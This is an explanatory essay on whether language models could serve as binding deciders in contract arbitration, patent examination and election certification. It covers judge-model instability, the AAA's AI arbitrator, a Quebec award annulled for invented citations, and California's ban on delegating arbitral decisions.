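# Language Models as Final Judges in Election Certification, Patent Examination and Contract Arbitration

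## What adjudication is and how it can be handed to a language model

Adjudication means applying an existing rule to a particular case, on the basis of a record, to reach a result that binds the people concerned. Courts do this when they decide lawsuits, as do private arbitrators and the many government offices that grant or refuse licences, benefits and patents. The work has always needed a person to read the papers, weigh the arguments and reach a conclusion. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now process the same papers as text and produce a conclusion with written reasons. Institutions have so far used such models mainly to search, sort and draft. Whether a model could also make the decision depends partly on what the decision requires and partly on how the model produces its output.

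In an invented example, a joiner fits shelves in a café and bills the owner $4,800. Their contract makes payment due after thirty days unless the customer reports a defect in writing within fourteen. On the ninth day, the owner emails that the long shelf "isn't sitting quite how we'd hoped" and asks if the joiner could drop by some time. He doesn't visit, and the bill goes unpaid. The joiner says nobody reported a defect, but the owner says her email reported one. Their contract sends disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom both sides accept in place of a court.

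### Rule, record, hearing and binding result

The rule here is the clause on payment and defects, together with the general law of contract, and both existed before the dispute. The record is the documents and other evidence on which the decision must rest, in this case the contract, the invoice, the email and perhaps a photograph of the shelf. A hearing lets the joiner and the owner each submit evidence and answer the other's case, in writing or in person. The binding result is the arbitrator's award, which the joiner can ask a court to enforce if the owner still refuses to pay.

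In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that the core of adjudication is the parties' guaranteed chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Courts, tribunals and boards of arbitration all guarantee this. A livestock judge at an agricultural fair must also be impartial, but nothing in that office guarantees exhibitors a hearing. Fuller derived the other requirements of adjudication from the guarantee. If the parties take part only through argument, their participation is meaningless unless the decider is impartial, there is some principle to argue from, and the decision stands up to reason. Contracts and elections don't have to meet this standard. A farmer who swaps potatoes for onions doesn't have to defend the trade on general grounds, and a majority wins because it is the majority. A ruling on the invoice that ignored the owner's reading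 of her own email would fail Fuller's test even if the amount were right.

In American administrative law, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines adjudication as an agency's process for formulating an "order", which means a final disposition in any matter other than rule making, including licensing. This definition depends on finality, and it covers decisions on paper applications that do not resemble a trial.

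Advice, prediction and clerical work are similar to adjudication, but each lacks one of its features. When the joiner's lawyer tells him he will probably win, she is giving advice, which he can ignore. An insurer with ten thousand such disputes on file might predict the outcome better than the lawyer, but a prediction can rest on anything that correlates with the result, including the size of the customer's business, while a ruling may rest only on the rule and the record. Clerical work, such as checking that the file is complete, prepares for a decision without settling anything in dispute. The line between clerical work and adjudication can blur, though, because counting the days would decide the case if the only question were whether the email arrived on day fourteen or day fifteen.

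Fuller also thought some tasks unfit for adjudication, whoever the judge, because each part of the answer changes every other part. He called these tasks polycentric. When two museums must split a bequest of paintings equally, the one that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne, and neither has a clear issue to argue. Fuller held that nearly every case has hidden polycentric elements, since a ruling can become a precedent for situations the decider never considered. The invoice dispute has only two parties and one question, but if the ruling counts vague emails as reports of a defect, other joiners will have to read their emails differently.

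### How a judge model produces a ruling

A judge model is a language model used to decide a case or score a text against a standard. "LLM-as-a-judge" began as a cheap way to score chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

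For the invoice, an operator would assemble one text containing the instructions, the contract clause, the governing law, the documents in the record, and each party's arguments. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The model produces both the reasons and the ruling this way, without a separate mechanism that looks up the rule and applies it.

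Having a model write its reasons before its ruling makes some difference. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on applying the same written rules to customer-support dialogues. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement between models from different providers averaged 0.71 with rules in English when they gave only a verdict, and 0.78 when they wrote a rationale first. The models also differed in how they read a rule. When a client had described the exceptional situation only indirectly, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model. The café owner's email is such a case because it never uses the word "defect", so who pays could depend on which model the arbitrator's institution happened to license.

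Legal materials fit the format well. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a popular model nearly the same materials that human judges had received in earlier experiments and found that it applied precedent correctly. Unlike with those experimental cases, the model may have seen a published case and its outcome in its training data. This can distort an experiment, but it is a more serious problem in adjudication because a party cannot rebut information that is not in the record. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), which had twenty models review papers for a machine-learning conference, hints at this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all eleven of the already decided papers that it reported recognizing, against an expected five. Eleven papers is a small sample, but the direction of the difference is worrying.

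The same file can also produce different rulings on different runs. The software usually picks each token by a weighted lottery, called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. Output can still vary at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference is enough to change which one is picked, and the rest of the text then follows from the new token.

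The company's engineers asked a model a thousand times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all thousand answers were the same, but the model ran somewhat more slowly.

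A language model can give different answers to the same legal question, which could change who wins a lawsuit. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from federal appeals on which the judges had split and asked models each question twenty times at temperature 0. Depending on the model, it chose different winners across runs for between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments.

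Those models dated from 2024 and were given deliberately hard questions. Newer models look steadier, though they were tested on other material. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each and gave the same answer every time on 91% of them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, found that nine recent models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts under repetition, reordering or a string of random characters in the prompt. The instability is concentrated in close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one fixed model compared chatbot answers and gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 items. On the other ten items, about a third of paired runs contradicted each other. Disputes that reach an arbitrator also tend to be close calls, since people settle the obvious ones.

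Argument can also change a judge model's verdict, sometimes without good reason. The Meta researchers found that scripted pushback, such as a false claim that three reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and the net effect was almost always lower accuracy. These results may not fully apply to tribunals, because the tasks included spotting toxic text and a tribunal can forbid parties to argue with a ruling after it is issued. Still, Fuller's guarantee is worth little if parties can change a verdict as easily through persistence as through proof.

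A bigger change comes when the provider replaces the model, because a new decider then applies the same rule to the same record. Guo gave the same papers and instructions to successive versions of Claude Opus. Version 4.6, from February 2026, placed 82% of the papers on the accept side. Version 5.5, from September, placed 12% there, and human reviewers placed 31%. Rerunning either version changed the decision on only one paper. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap grew to 79 percentage points. On a further 57 papers, the two versions largely agreed about which were better (a correlation of 0.73) but disagreed about where to draw the line between accept and reject, which determines the outcome of a yes-or-no ruling. The shift may well be smaller for contract clauses, because whether an email reports a defect is a less vague question than whether a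 paper deserves acceptance.

A newer version of a model is not reliably a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models and found no robust gain from one to the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), swapping one version of a Mistral model for a neighbouring one replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

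An institution that rents its model cannot keep using a version after the provider retires it. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, and requests to it fail after the retirement date. A court that reviewed the joiner's award a year later might therefore be unable to run the same model on the same file. An institution could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, using openly published weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the fixes that Thinking Machines describes. The model would then stay the same and its output would be repeatable, though it could still be consistently wrong.

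### Five levels of delegation

How much any of this affects the joiner and the café owner depends on how much of the decision the model makes. At level 1, clerical help, the model converts the scanned invoice to text, files the email under its date and drafts the letter telling both sides the timetable. The arbitrator reads every original document and makes the decision, so a wrong date does harm only if she misses it.

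Level 2 is search and summary. The model picks out the clause on defects, finds earlier awards about vague complaints and condenses forty emails into a page. The arbitrator still decides, but from what the model has selected and summarized. If the summary reduces the owner's message to "customer asked for a follow-up visit", it leaves out the disputed point before the arbitrator can consider it, and the award will still appear to be entirely the arbitrator's work.

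At level 3 the model writes a draft that a human signs. The draft states that the email reported no defect and that the owner owes $4,800, and it gives reasons. It has no force until the arbitrator signs it. She may check it closely or only glance at it, and the finished award can read the same either way. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes a glance more likely. An award may be set aside, or annulled, even if she has signed it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada set one aside for overreliance on AI.

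At level 4 the model's decision stands unless someone asks for a human. The award goes straight to both parties, with a notice that either has, say, twenty-one days to request an arbitrator. Here the model becomes a final arbiter, meaning that its ruling takes effect without another decider's approval. The café owner now has to request the human attention she used to get automatically, and she has to think it worth the fee and the trouble. If she misses the deadline, no person will have read her email to decide the case.

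At level 5, the parties can no longer request human review, and the award is final when it is issued. A court might still annul it for a serious procedural fault, but would not ordinarily reconsider whether the email reported a defect. The largest legal change on the scale is between levels 3 and 4, where human approval is no longer required, though an arbitrator who signs every award without reviewing it has already made that change in practice.

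In December 2026, humans still make the final decision in all three settings. Contract arbitration, which decides what one party to an agreement owes the other, has reached level 3. The American Arbitration Association and its international centre (AAA-ICDR) offer an AI arbitrator that drafts awards in some construction disputes for a human to authorize. Patent examination, which decides whether a claimed invention meets the legal conditions for a patent, is at level 2. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) describes the US patent office's AI tools as finding and ranking earlier documents, while examiners make the ruling. Election certification, which declares a count complete and its result final, is at level 1. It is usually a ministerial duty, meaning that officials have no discretion once its conditions are met, and language models do at most clerical work around the count.

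## Contract arbitration

An arbitrator gets her power from a contract. She holds no public office, and her award binds only the parties. They can choose the arbitrator or agree on how to appoint one, and they can set the procedure, including whether anyone testifies. If they can agree to all of that, it seems they could also agree to let a language model decide. Courts have not settled whether they would enforce the result, but they have begun to hear complaints that arbitrators handed the work to a model without telling the parties.

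### What makes an award binding

The Federal Arbitration Act, which the US Congress passed in 1925, requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses in commercial contracts. Under section 9, the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award. Confirmation turns the award into a court judgment, so a joiner awarded $4,800 can collect it the way any creditor with a judgment can.

The losing party can challenge the award only on a few grounds. Under section 10, a court may annul the award if a party obtained it by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator was evidently partial, refused to hear material evidence, otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party, or exceeded her powers. Section 11 lets a court correct obvious mistakes, such as a sum added up wrongly. Neither section covers misreading the contract or getting the law wrong.

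Parties cannot add to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award, even by agreement. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy maker Mattel had agreed that a court could overturn their award if the arbitrator made an error of law. The Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds are exclusive, but left open whether parties might get wider review under some other law. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, covers international awards. Article V lets a court refuse to enforce a foreign award if, for example, a party could not properly present its case, the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, or enforcement would offend public policy. It does not let a court refuse enforcement because the arbitrator made a mistake of law.

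So if an arbitrator rules that "isn't sitting quite how we'd hoped" doesn't count as reporting a defect, the café owner pays, even if most judges would have read her email the other way. People accept this because they get a quick and final answer from someone they helped choose. A model acting as arbitrator would have the same protection from review, so its errors of law would be as hard to correct as a person's. Some of the remaining grounds for review would also be hard to apply to a model. Courts know what it means for an arbitrator to have a financial interest in the outcome, but they have no settled test for evident partiality in a program.

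### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

No large arbitral institution has yet fully replaced an arbitrator with a model. The American Arbitration Association has come closest with a tool it launched on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that hosted a webinar on it. AAA-ICDR said at the launch that it then refined the tool with expert-labelled examples.

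Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force in their current form since February, the claimant describes the dispute on an online platform and pays $2,500. This covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. For the joiner that would be more than half of what he is owed, though the award can shift the cost to the loser. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to a conventional arbitrator if the contract calls for the association's arbitration.

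If both parties agree, each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities in turn. The model summarizes them, and the parties check the summaries. If a café owner found that the summary of her email left out the disputed point, she could object, and the human arbitrator would see her objection. The model also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, and a party can object to the choice for reasons such as bias.

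According to the American Arbitration Association's page *AI Arbitrator*, the model next summarizes and analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator edits the summaries and gives feedback on the analyses. The model then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft, and by using the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify about the case. An owner who lost would therefore have no ordinary way to learn whether the arbitrator had reworked the draft or signed it unchanged.

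The association says on its website that the tool does not decide cases on its own. Under its rules, however, both parties consent to have the tool "make a preliminary decision in the case", which a human then reviews and finalizes. These statements are compatible because a preliminary decision binds nobody, but a lawyer could quote the rule to argue that the model does part of the deciding.

The record poses a similar difficulty. The rules limit both the model and the human to the arguments and evidence the parties submit. But the model was trained partly on old awards that neither party submitted, and a party who thinks those awards misread vague complaints cannot argue against them. Human arbitrators are also influenced by their past cases, so this is a difference of degree, but a party can at least look up a human arbitrator's career and object to her.

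#### Savings and use so far

The association puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time, but its page gives neither the number of cases behind these figures nor the method of comparison. The time saving also doesn't match the association's other projection, reported in Akin Gump's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR*, that a low-value case would take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%. The deadlines in the rules leave room for doubt about both time estimates. If both sides used all the time allowed for the response, the two main submissions and a reply, and the arbitrator used her full five days, the case would take nine weeks, not counting any time for checking the summaries.

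The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said that requests to use the tool had flooded in since the launch, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Yet the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The firm attributed this partly to the need for both sides to agree. That would reconcile the two accounts, because a request from one side cannot proceed if the other declines, and a party that owes money seldom gains from a faster ruling.

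By June the association was citing "early results" for its savings, which suggests that it had completed some cases, or at least some kind of trial. It keeps its cases confidential, so the public might not learn of a first award. In March it had promised to extend the tool to other disputes later in the year (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, 2026), but in June its website still offered the tool only for construction cases. A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might rule.

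### The Quebec award

The association's users know that a model will draft their award, but the parties in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* concluded that a model had drafted theirs without their agreement. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time that a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

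The association represents residential care providers, among them the Centre de Santé Osman, which provided services to Quebec's public health authority. Under their agreement, a provider with a complaint had 90 days to give written notice of it. Osman and the authority disagreed about retroactive payments in 2021. Nearly three years later, the association gave notice of a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars, and the authority replied that the deadline had long passed. The outcome therefore depended on whether a contract could validly impose such a short deadline. In August 2025, the arbitrator ruled that it could and dismissed the claim.

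His award relied on five authorities, and none of them existed. It cited other cases only when summarizing the parties' arguments. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) published the relevant part of the judgment in translation. Nobody could find the article that the award attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The case numbers given for three court decisions belonged to decisions on unrelated subjects. The fifth authority was an earlier arbitration award that had supposedly accepted a contractual deadline of 30 days, but Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that there was no such award. A real decision with a similar number involved a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the province's labour code, so the decision couldn't show that a contract may set one.

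The judge rejected the objection that he needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. He noted that civil cases require only proof on a balance of probabilities, and that anyone could look up the case numbers. Since every legal authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the output. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person hear them and decide. Fuller's guarantee of a hearing supports the same conclusion, since arguments addressed to one person are wasted if something else makes the decision.

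Quebec's procedural code allows annulment only when an arbitrator departs significantly from the applicable procedure, so delegation alone was not enough to annul the award. The court asked how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how it affected the result. The invented cases were central to the reasoning, and checking them might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The court found that the breach had probably affected the outcome and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

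The judge did not object to lawyers using language models to summarize documents, transcribe recordings or polish a draft. He also accepted that an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or affected only a minor issue, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a correct decision despite such a defect. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* notes that the use of AI was not itself the ground for annulment.

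The step from invented citations to a delegated decision is the weakest part of the reasoning. An arbitrator could decide the deadline question himself and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless, but the decision would still be his. The judge's inference is reasonable when nothing genuine supports the award, but an arbitrator who had a model decide everything could avoid leaving that evidence by checking that the citations were real before signing. The parties would probably never find out, so the test is better at catching carelessness than delegation.

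Some of the court's description of the technology is also doubtful. The judge wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, and are therefore too rigid for decisions that call for discretion. This fits older software better than language models, whose answers can vary from run to run. His worry about confidentiality is better founded, at least for public chatbots, because an arbitrator who pastes a file into one may disclose the parties' secrets and her own deliberations.

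### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court was asked to rule on the same kind of complaint but never did. A consumer named LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam game store. In April 2025, he asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". He relied on two of the section 10 grounds, misbehaviour and exceeding powers.

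LaPaglia's evidence was much thinner than the evidence in the Quebec case. According to the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award only 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The arbitrator had allegedly said that he used ChatGPT for writing and that he wanted to finish before a trip. The award also contained statements about other companies, such as the game platform Roblox, that LaPaglia said were not in the record. LaPaglia had also asked ChatGPT, which replied that the award was probably machine-written. Partly for that reason, a legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), called the claim "iffy."

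A person can write 29 pages in two weeks, and a chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence. The complaint is strongest on the outside facts, because an arbitrator who relies on material the parties never saw denies them a chance to answer it, whether it came from his own research or from a model.

In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 that federal courts require for ordinary disputes between citizens of different states. The award therefore stood, and the court did not rule on any question about AI.

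The Quebec claimants might well have lost in the United States. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to annul an award. The losing party would have to argue, as LaPaglia did, that an arbitrator exceeds her powers when she lets a model decide. Courts in other countries may be more likely to follow the Quebec approach. Wolters Kluwer notes that Quebec's rule on departures from the agreed procedure closely resembles the one in Article V of the New York Convention. Most courts that apply the Convention's rule also look for a serious defect or a link between the defect and the outcome.

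### Rules against delegation

California has since enacted Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It provides that an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), so the ban should apply from the start of 2027.

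The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, arguing that well-meant safeguards could hold back responsible use of new technology. The association had a clear interest in the bill. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, had read an early version to mean that arbitrations based in California could not use the association's AI arbitrator at all. Legislators later removed several provisions, including one that barred AI from replacing the human arbitrator's independent analysis and another that made the arbitrator responsible for the whole award, but they kept the ban on delegating "any part" of the decision.

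Whether the association's tool now breaks California law depends on how courts read those two words. The association can argue that the arbitrator decides everything, because she may rewrite the whole draft. An opponent can point to the model's "preliminary decision" and to the issue analyses that reach the arbitrator before she has written anything. The wording seems to favor the opponent, but a court might still hesitate to forbid a procedure that both sides had knowingly chosen. The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty and does not specify whether an award made in breach of it is void.

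The statute may also conflict with federal law. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration, and Horton thinks a categorical state ban on AI could fail for this reason. He can imagine narrower rules, such as allowing fully automated arbitration only with certain guarantees of fairness and transparency.

Arbitral institutions have mostly relied on guidance. According to Mayer Brown, the bodies that have issued guidelines on AI include the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, the American Arbitration Association, China's international arbitration commission, and the arbitration centres of Stockholm, Vienna and Silicon Valley. The American association's guidance requires its arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check a tool's output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used, according to Bloomberg Government.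 This disclosure requirement is broader than California's, which covers only information from outside the record. JAMS, the association's large American competitor, offers AI transcription, but as of February 2026 its guidelines covered only disputes about AI systems, not arbitrators' use of them.

Guidelines like these don't have the force of a statute, but they could still matter in court. If a contract adopts an institution's rules and those rules include its policy on AI, an arbitrator who breaks the policy has arguably departed from the agreed procedure. The Quebec court acted on that kind of breach.

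### Consent to a model arbitrator

None of these rulings covers a case in which the parties openly agree to let a model decide without a human. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define arbitration, and its drafters had human arbitrators in mind. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. This would favour enforcing a contract that names a model. She nevertheless considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

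Suppose two building firms of similar size, both with lawyers, agree to send every invoice dispute below $20,000 to a named model. The Quebec judgment applies only partly to them. The arbitrator there was at fault for replacing the decider the parties had chosen, whereas these firms would get the one they chose. The judge's other reasons are more relevant. He held that a decision's legitimacy depends on reasons from the person who decides, and that public trust suffers when people believe a machine has judged them. The two firms cannot waive the public's interest in that trust, although a private dispute over an invoice puts little of it at risk.

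California's ban also fits such a contract badly, because it forbids an arbitrator to delegate her decision and here there would be no human arbitrator. A court might rule that only a person can be an arbitrator. The firms' agreement might then fall outside arbitration law but still be enforceable as an ordinary contract. Some contracts already let an accountant or a surveyor fix a price that both sides must pay, and others tie rent to a published index. A firm that refused to pay the model's figure might likewise be in breach of contract. The winner would then have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, without the fast confirmation that section 9 provides, and the loser could raise any defence that contract law allows.

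Even careful firms would need to know which version of a model they were agreeing to. The American Arbitration Association applies the version of its rules in force on the filing date, but there is no matching provision for the model. If the provider replaces the model after the contract is signed, the firms could in effect have a different arbitrator by the time a dispute arises. They could solve this by naming a version in the arbitration clause, and a date after which the clause lapses if that version is no longer available.

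Consent is much weaker when a customer clicks "I agree" on a phone company's standard terms. She hasn't negotiated the arbitration clause and probably hasn't read it. American courts generally enforce such clauses anyway. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that they had paid about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule that would have let them bring a class action despite the contract. If a court treated a model as another kind of arbitrator, a company could try to impose one through its standard terms. Horton has called this "forced robot arbitration" in an article of that title.

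For now, the association's tool offers customers some protection from this. "No one can force you to do it," its representative said in Mayer Brown's webinar. Under the rules, the responding party has ten business days to agree after a claim arrives, with no exception for people whose contract already names the AI arbitrator. But Quinn Emanuel describes agreement in advance as one of the two ways into the process, and a company could argue that its standard terms count as that agreement. The association also expects the tool to eventually reach consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract alone. These protections are the association's own rules, which it can amend and competitors need not copy.

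A company would also know far more about the model than its customers do. It could run thousands of its old disputes through the same model, or a similar one, and adjust its contract terms until it won more of them. A customer with a single complaint has no such files and no reason to run these tests. Companies that arbitrate often already have a similar advantage with human arbitrators, because their lawyers remember how each one tends to rule, but they can't privately test a human arbitrator on as many cases as they like.

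The comparison is less one-sided for small claims. A customer with a $200 complaint will not use the association's present service at $2,500 a filing, but a model working alone could cost her almost nothing. She might well prefer that to no hearing. For this to be her choice, though, the offer has to come after the dispute has arisen, when she knows what is at stake, and if she refuses, she must still have a human arbitrator or a small claims court that she can afford.

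## Patent examination

A patent's owner can stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention for up to 20 years, yet only the applicant and a government examiner normally take part in the decision to grant it. An arbitrator's award, by contrast, binds two parties who both had a chance to argue. In the United States, patent examiners work for the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). It employed 8,944 of them in September 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

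### What an examiner decides

A patent application consists mainly of a specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it, and claims, which define what the owner would control. The examiner decides what each claim means and then tests it for eligibility, novelty, obviousness and adequate description.

Suppose the joiner from the café dispute designs a bracket that makes crooked shelves easy to correct. He claims a shelf bracket with a wall plate, an arm hinged to the plate, a screw that raises or lowers the free end of the arm, and a level indicator on the arm. The examiner searches the prior art (everything already public) and finds two documents. A 1998 patent shows a bracket with a plate, a hinged arm and an adjusting screw. A painted line on its arm meets a notch when the arm is square to the plate. A 2009 catalogue shows a curtain rail with a built-in spirit-level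 vial, so the fitter needs no separate tool.

The case could depend on what "level indicator" means. American examiners give a claim its broadest reasonable meaning in light of the specification. If the term covers the painted line, the 1998 bracket has every part of the claim, and the claim is not new. The joiner will answer that his specification describes only bubble vials, and that a painted line can't show whether a shelf is level on a crooked wall. If the examiner accepts this, neither document alone contains the whole invention, and the claim passes the novelty test.

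When judging obviousness, the examiner may combine documents. She asks whether a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention obvious before the joiner applied. Adding the curtain rail's vial to the old bracket produces his bracket, and the catalogue gives a reason to add it, so she would probably reject the claim. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a rigid formula for such combinations, which leaves examiners a good deal of discretion. She also has to guard against hindsight, because many inventions look like a sum of old parts once somebody has put them together.

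The other two tests are easier for this bracket to meet. Laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas are not eligible for patents, but a bracket is none of these. The description must be clear and complete enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, and the claims must have reasonably clear limits. The examiner might object that "level indicator" is too vague.

The examiner sends her findings to the joiner in a letter called an office action. He can argue back or narrow the claim, perhaps by adding a spring that locks the screw once the arm is level. She then examines his response and either allows the claim or issues a final rejection.

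### Wrong refusals and wrong grants

If the examiner wrongly refuses the claim, the joiner can pay for another round of examination or appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), which uses the Board's decisions to test language models, outlines the procedure. The applicant files a brief, the examiner answers, the applicant may reply, and the Board rules in writing. If the joiner loses the appeal, he can go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, or sue the office in a federal district court, where he can bring new evidence.

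If the examiner wrongly grants the joiner's claim, nobody in the proceeding has a reason to complain. The hardware companies that now need the joiner's permission may not hear of the patent until his lawyer writes to them. After the patent office publishes an application, anyone has a limited time to send it relevant documents, but few companies read the hundreds of thousands of applications it publishes each year. Fuller's guarantee of a hearing therefore protects the applicant but not most of the others whom the decision binds.

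The law makes a wrongly granted patent hard to invalidate. Section 282 of the Patent Act requires courts to presume a patent valid and puts the burden of proof on the challenger. In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the software company i4i had won a $200 million verdict against Microsoft over a patent on editing documents. Microsoft argued that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold a program containing the invention more than a year before applying, and that the examiner had never considered that program. The Supreme Court held that a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence even when the examiner did not have that evidence, although a jury may give it more weight.

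A challenger can also ask the Board to cancel a patent through inter partes review, a procedure based on earlier patents and publications. The challenger has to show only that the claim is more likely invalid than not. But the office may decline to hear the case, and the fees alone run to tens of thousands of dollars. GAO cites a study in which about 40% of the patents challenged in federal court turned out to be invalid. Few patents reach court, and those that do may be unusual, so the 40% figure is not an error rate for patents in general.

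The imbalance would matter a great deal at level 4 of the delegation scale, where a model's decision stands unless someone requests human review. Refused applicants would request it, but hardly anyone would do so for a grant. A model that granted patents too freely would therefore produce fewer appeals than an accurate one, and an office that judged the model by its appeals would think it was working well. To catch wrongly granted patents, the office would have to send a random sample of grants to human examiners.

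### Time, output and the backlog

The US patent office has strong reasons to want help. An examiner gets about 20 hours per application on average, according to GAO, and the search for prior art can take half of that. The allowance varies with the examiner's seniority and the technology. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communication. The office measures output in "counts", giving 1.25 for a first office action and at most 0.5 for each later step. Some examiners said that applicants exploit this by rewriting their claims after the first rejection, when the examiner has little time left. One reported getting four hours for a final rejection.

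The US Government Accountability Office held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected patent examiners, who said that the Patent and Trademark Office values output above quality. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality, and they can get a passing quality score even if their supervisors find errors in all the work they review. The patent office's own figures for fiscal 2023 show that 16% of patents failed at least one of the four legal requirements.

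The backlog of unexamined patent applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025. In March 2026 testimony, USPTO director Squires (2026) set a target of about 688,000 by the end of September. The next month, the USPTO (2026) announced that first office actions were outpacing new applications for the first time in nearly a decade. But the backlog was still about 756,000 in August, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026). Applicants were also waiting 11% longer for a final decision than in January 2025.

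To reduce the backlog, the office has cut examiners' training, expanded AI search and required examiners to review more applications. The share of examiners who leave each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its longer-term goal of fewer than 599,000 applications before 2031 unless that share falls. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could cause more examiners to leave.

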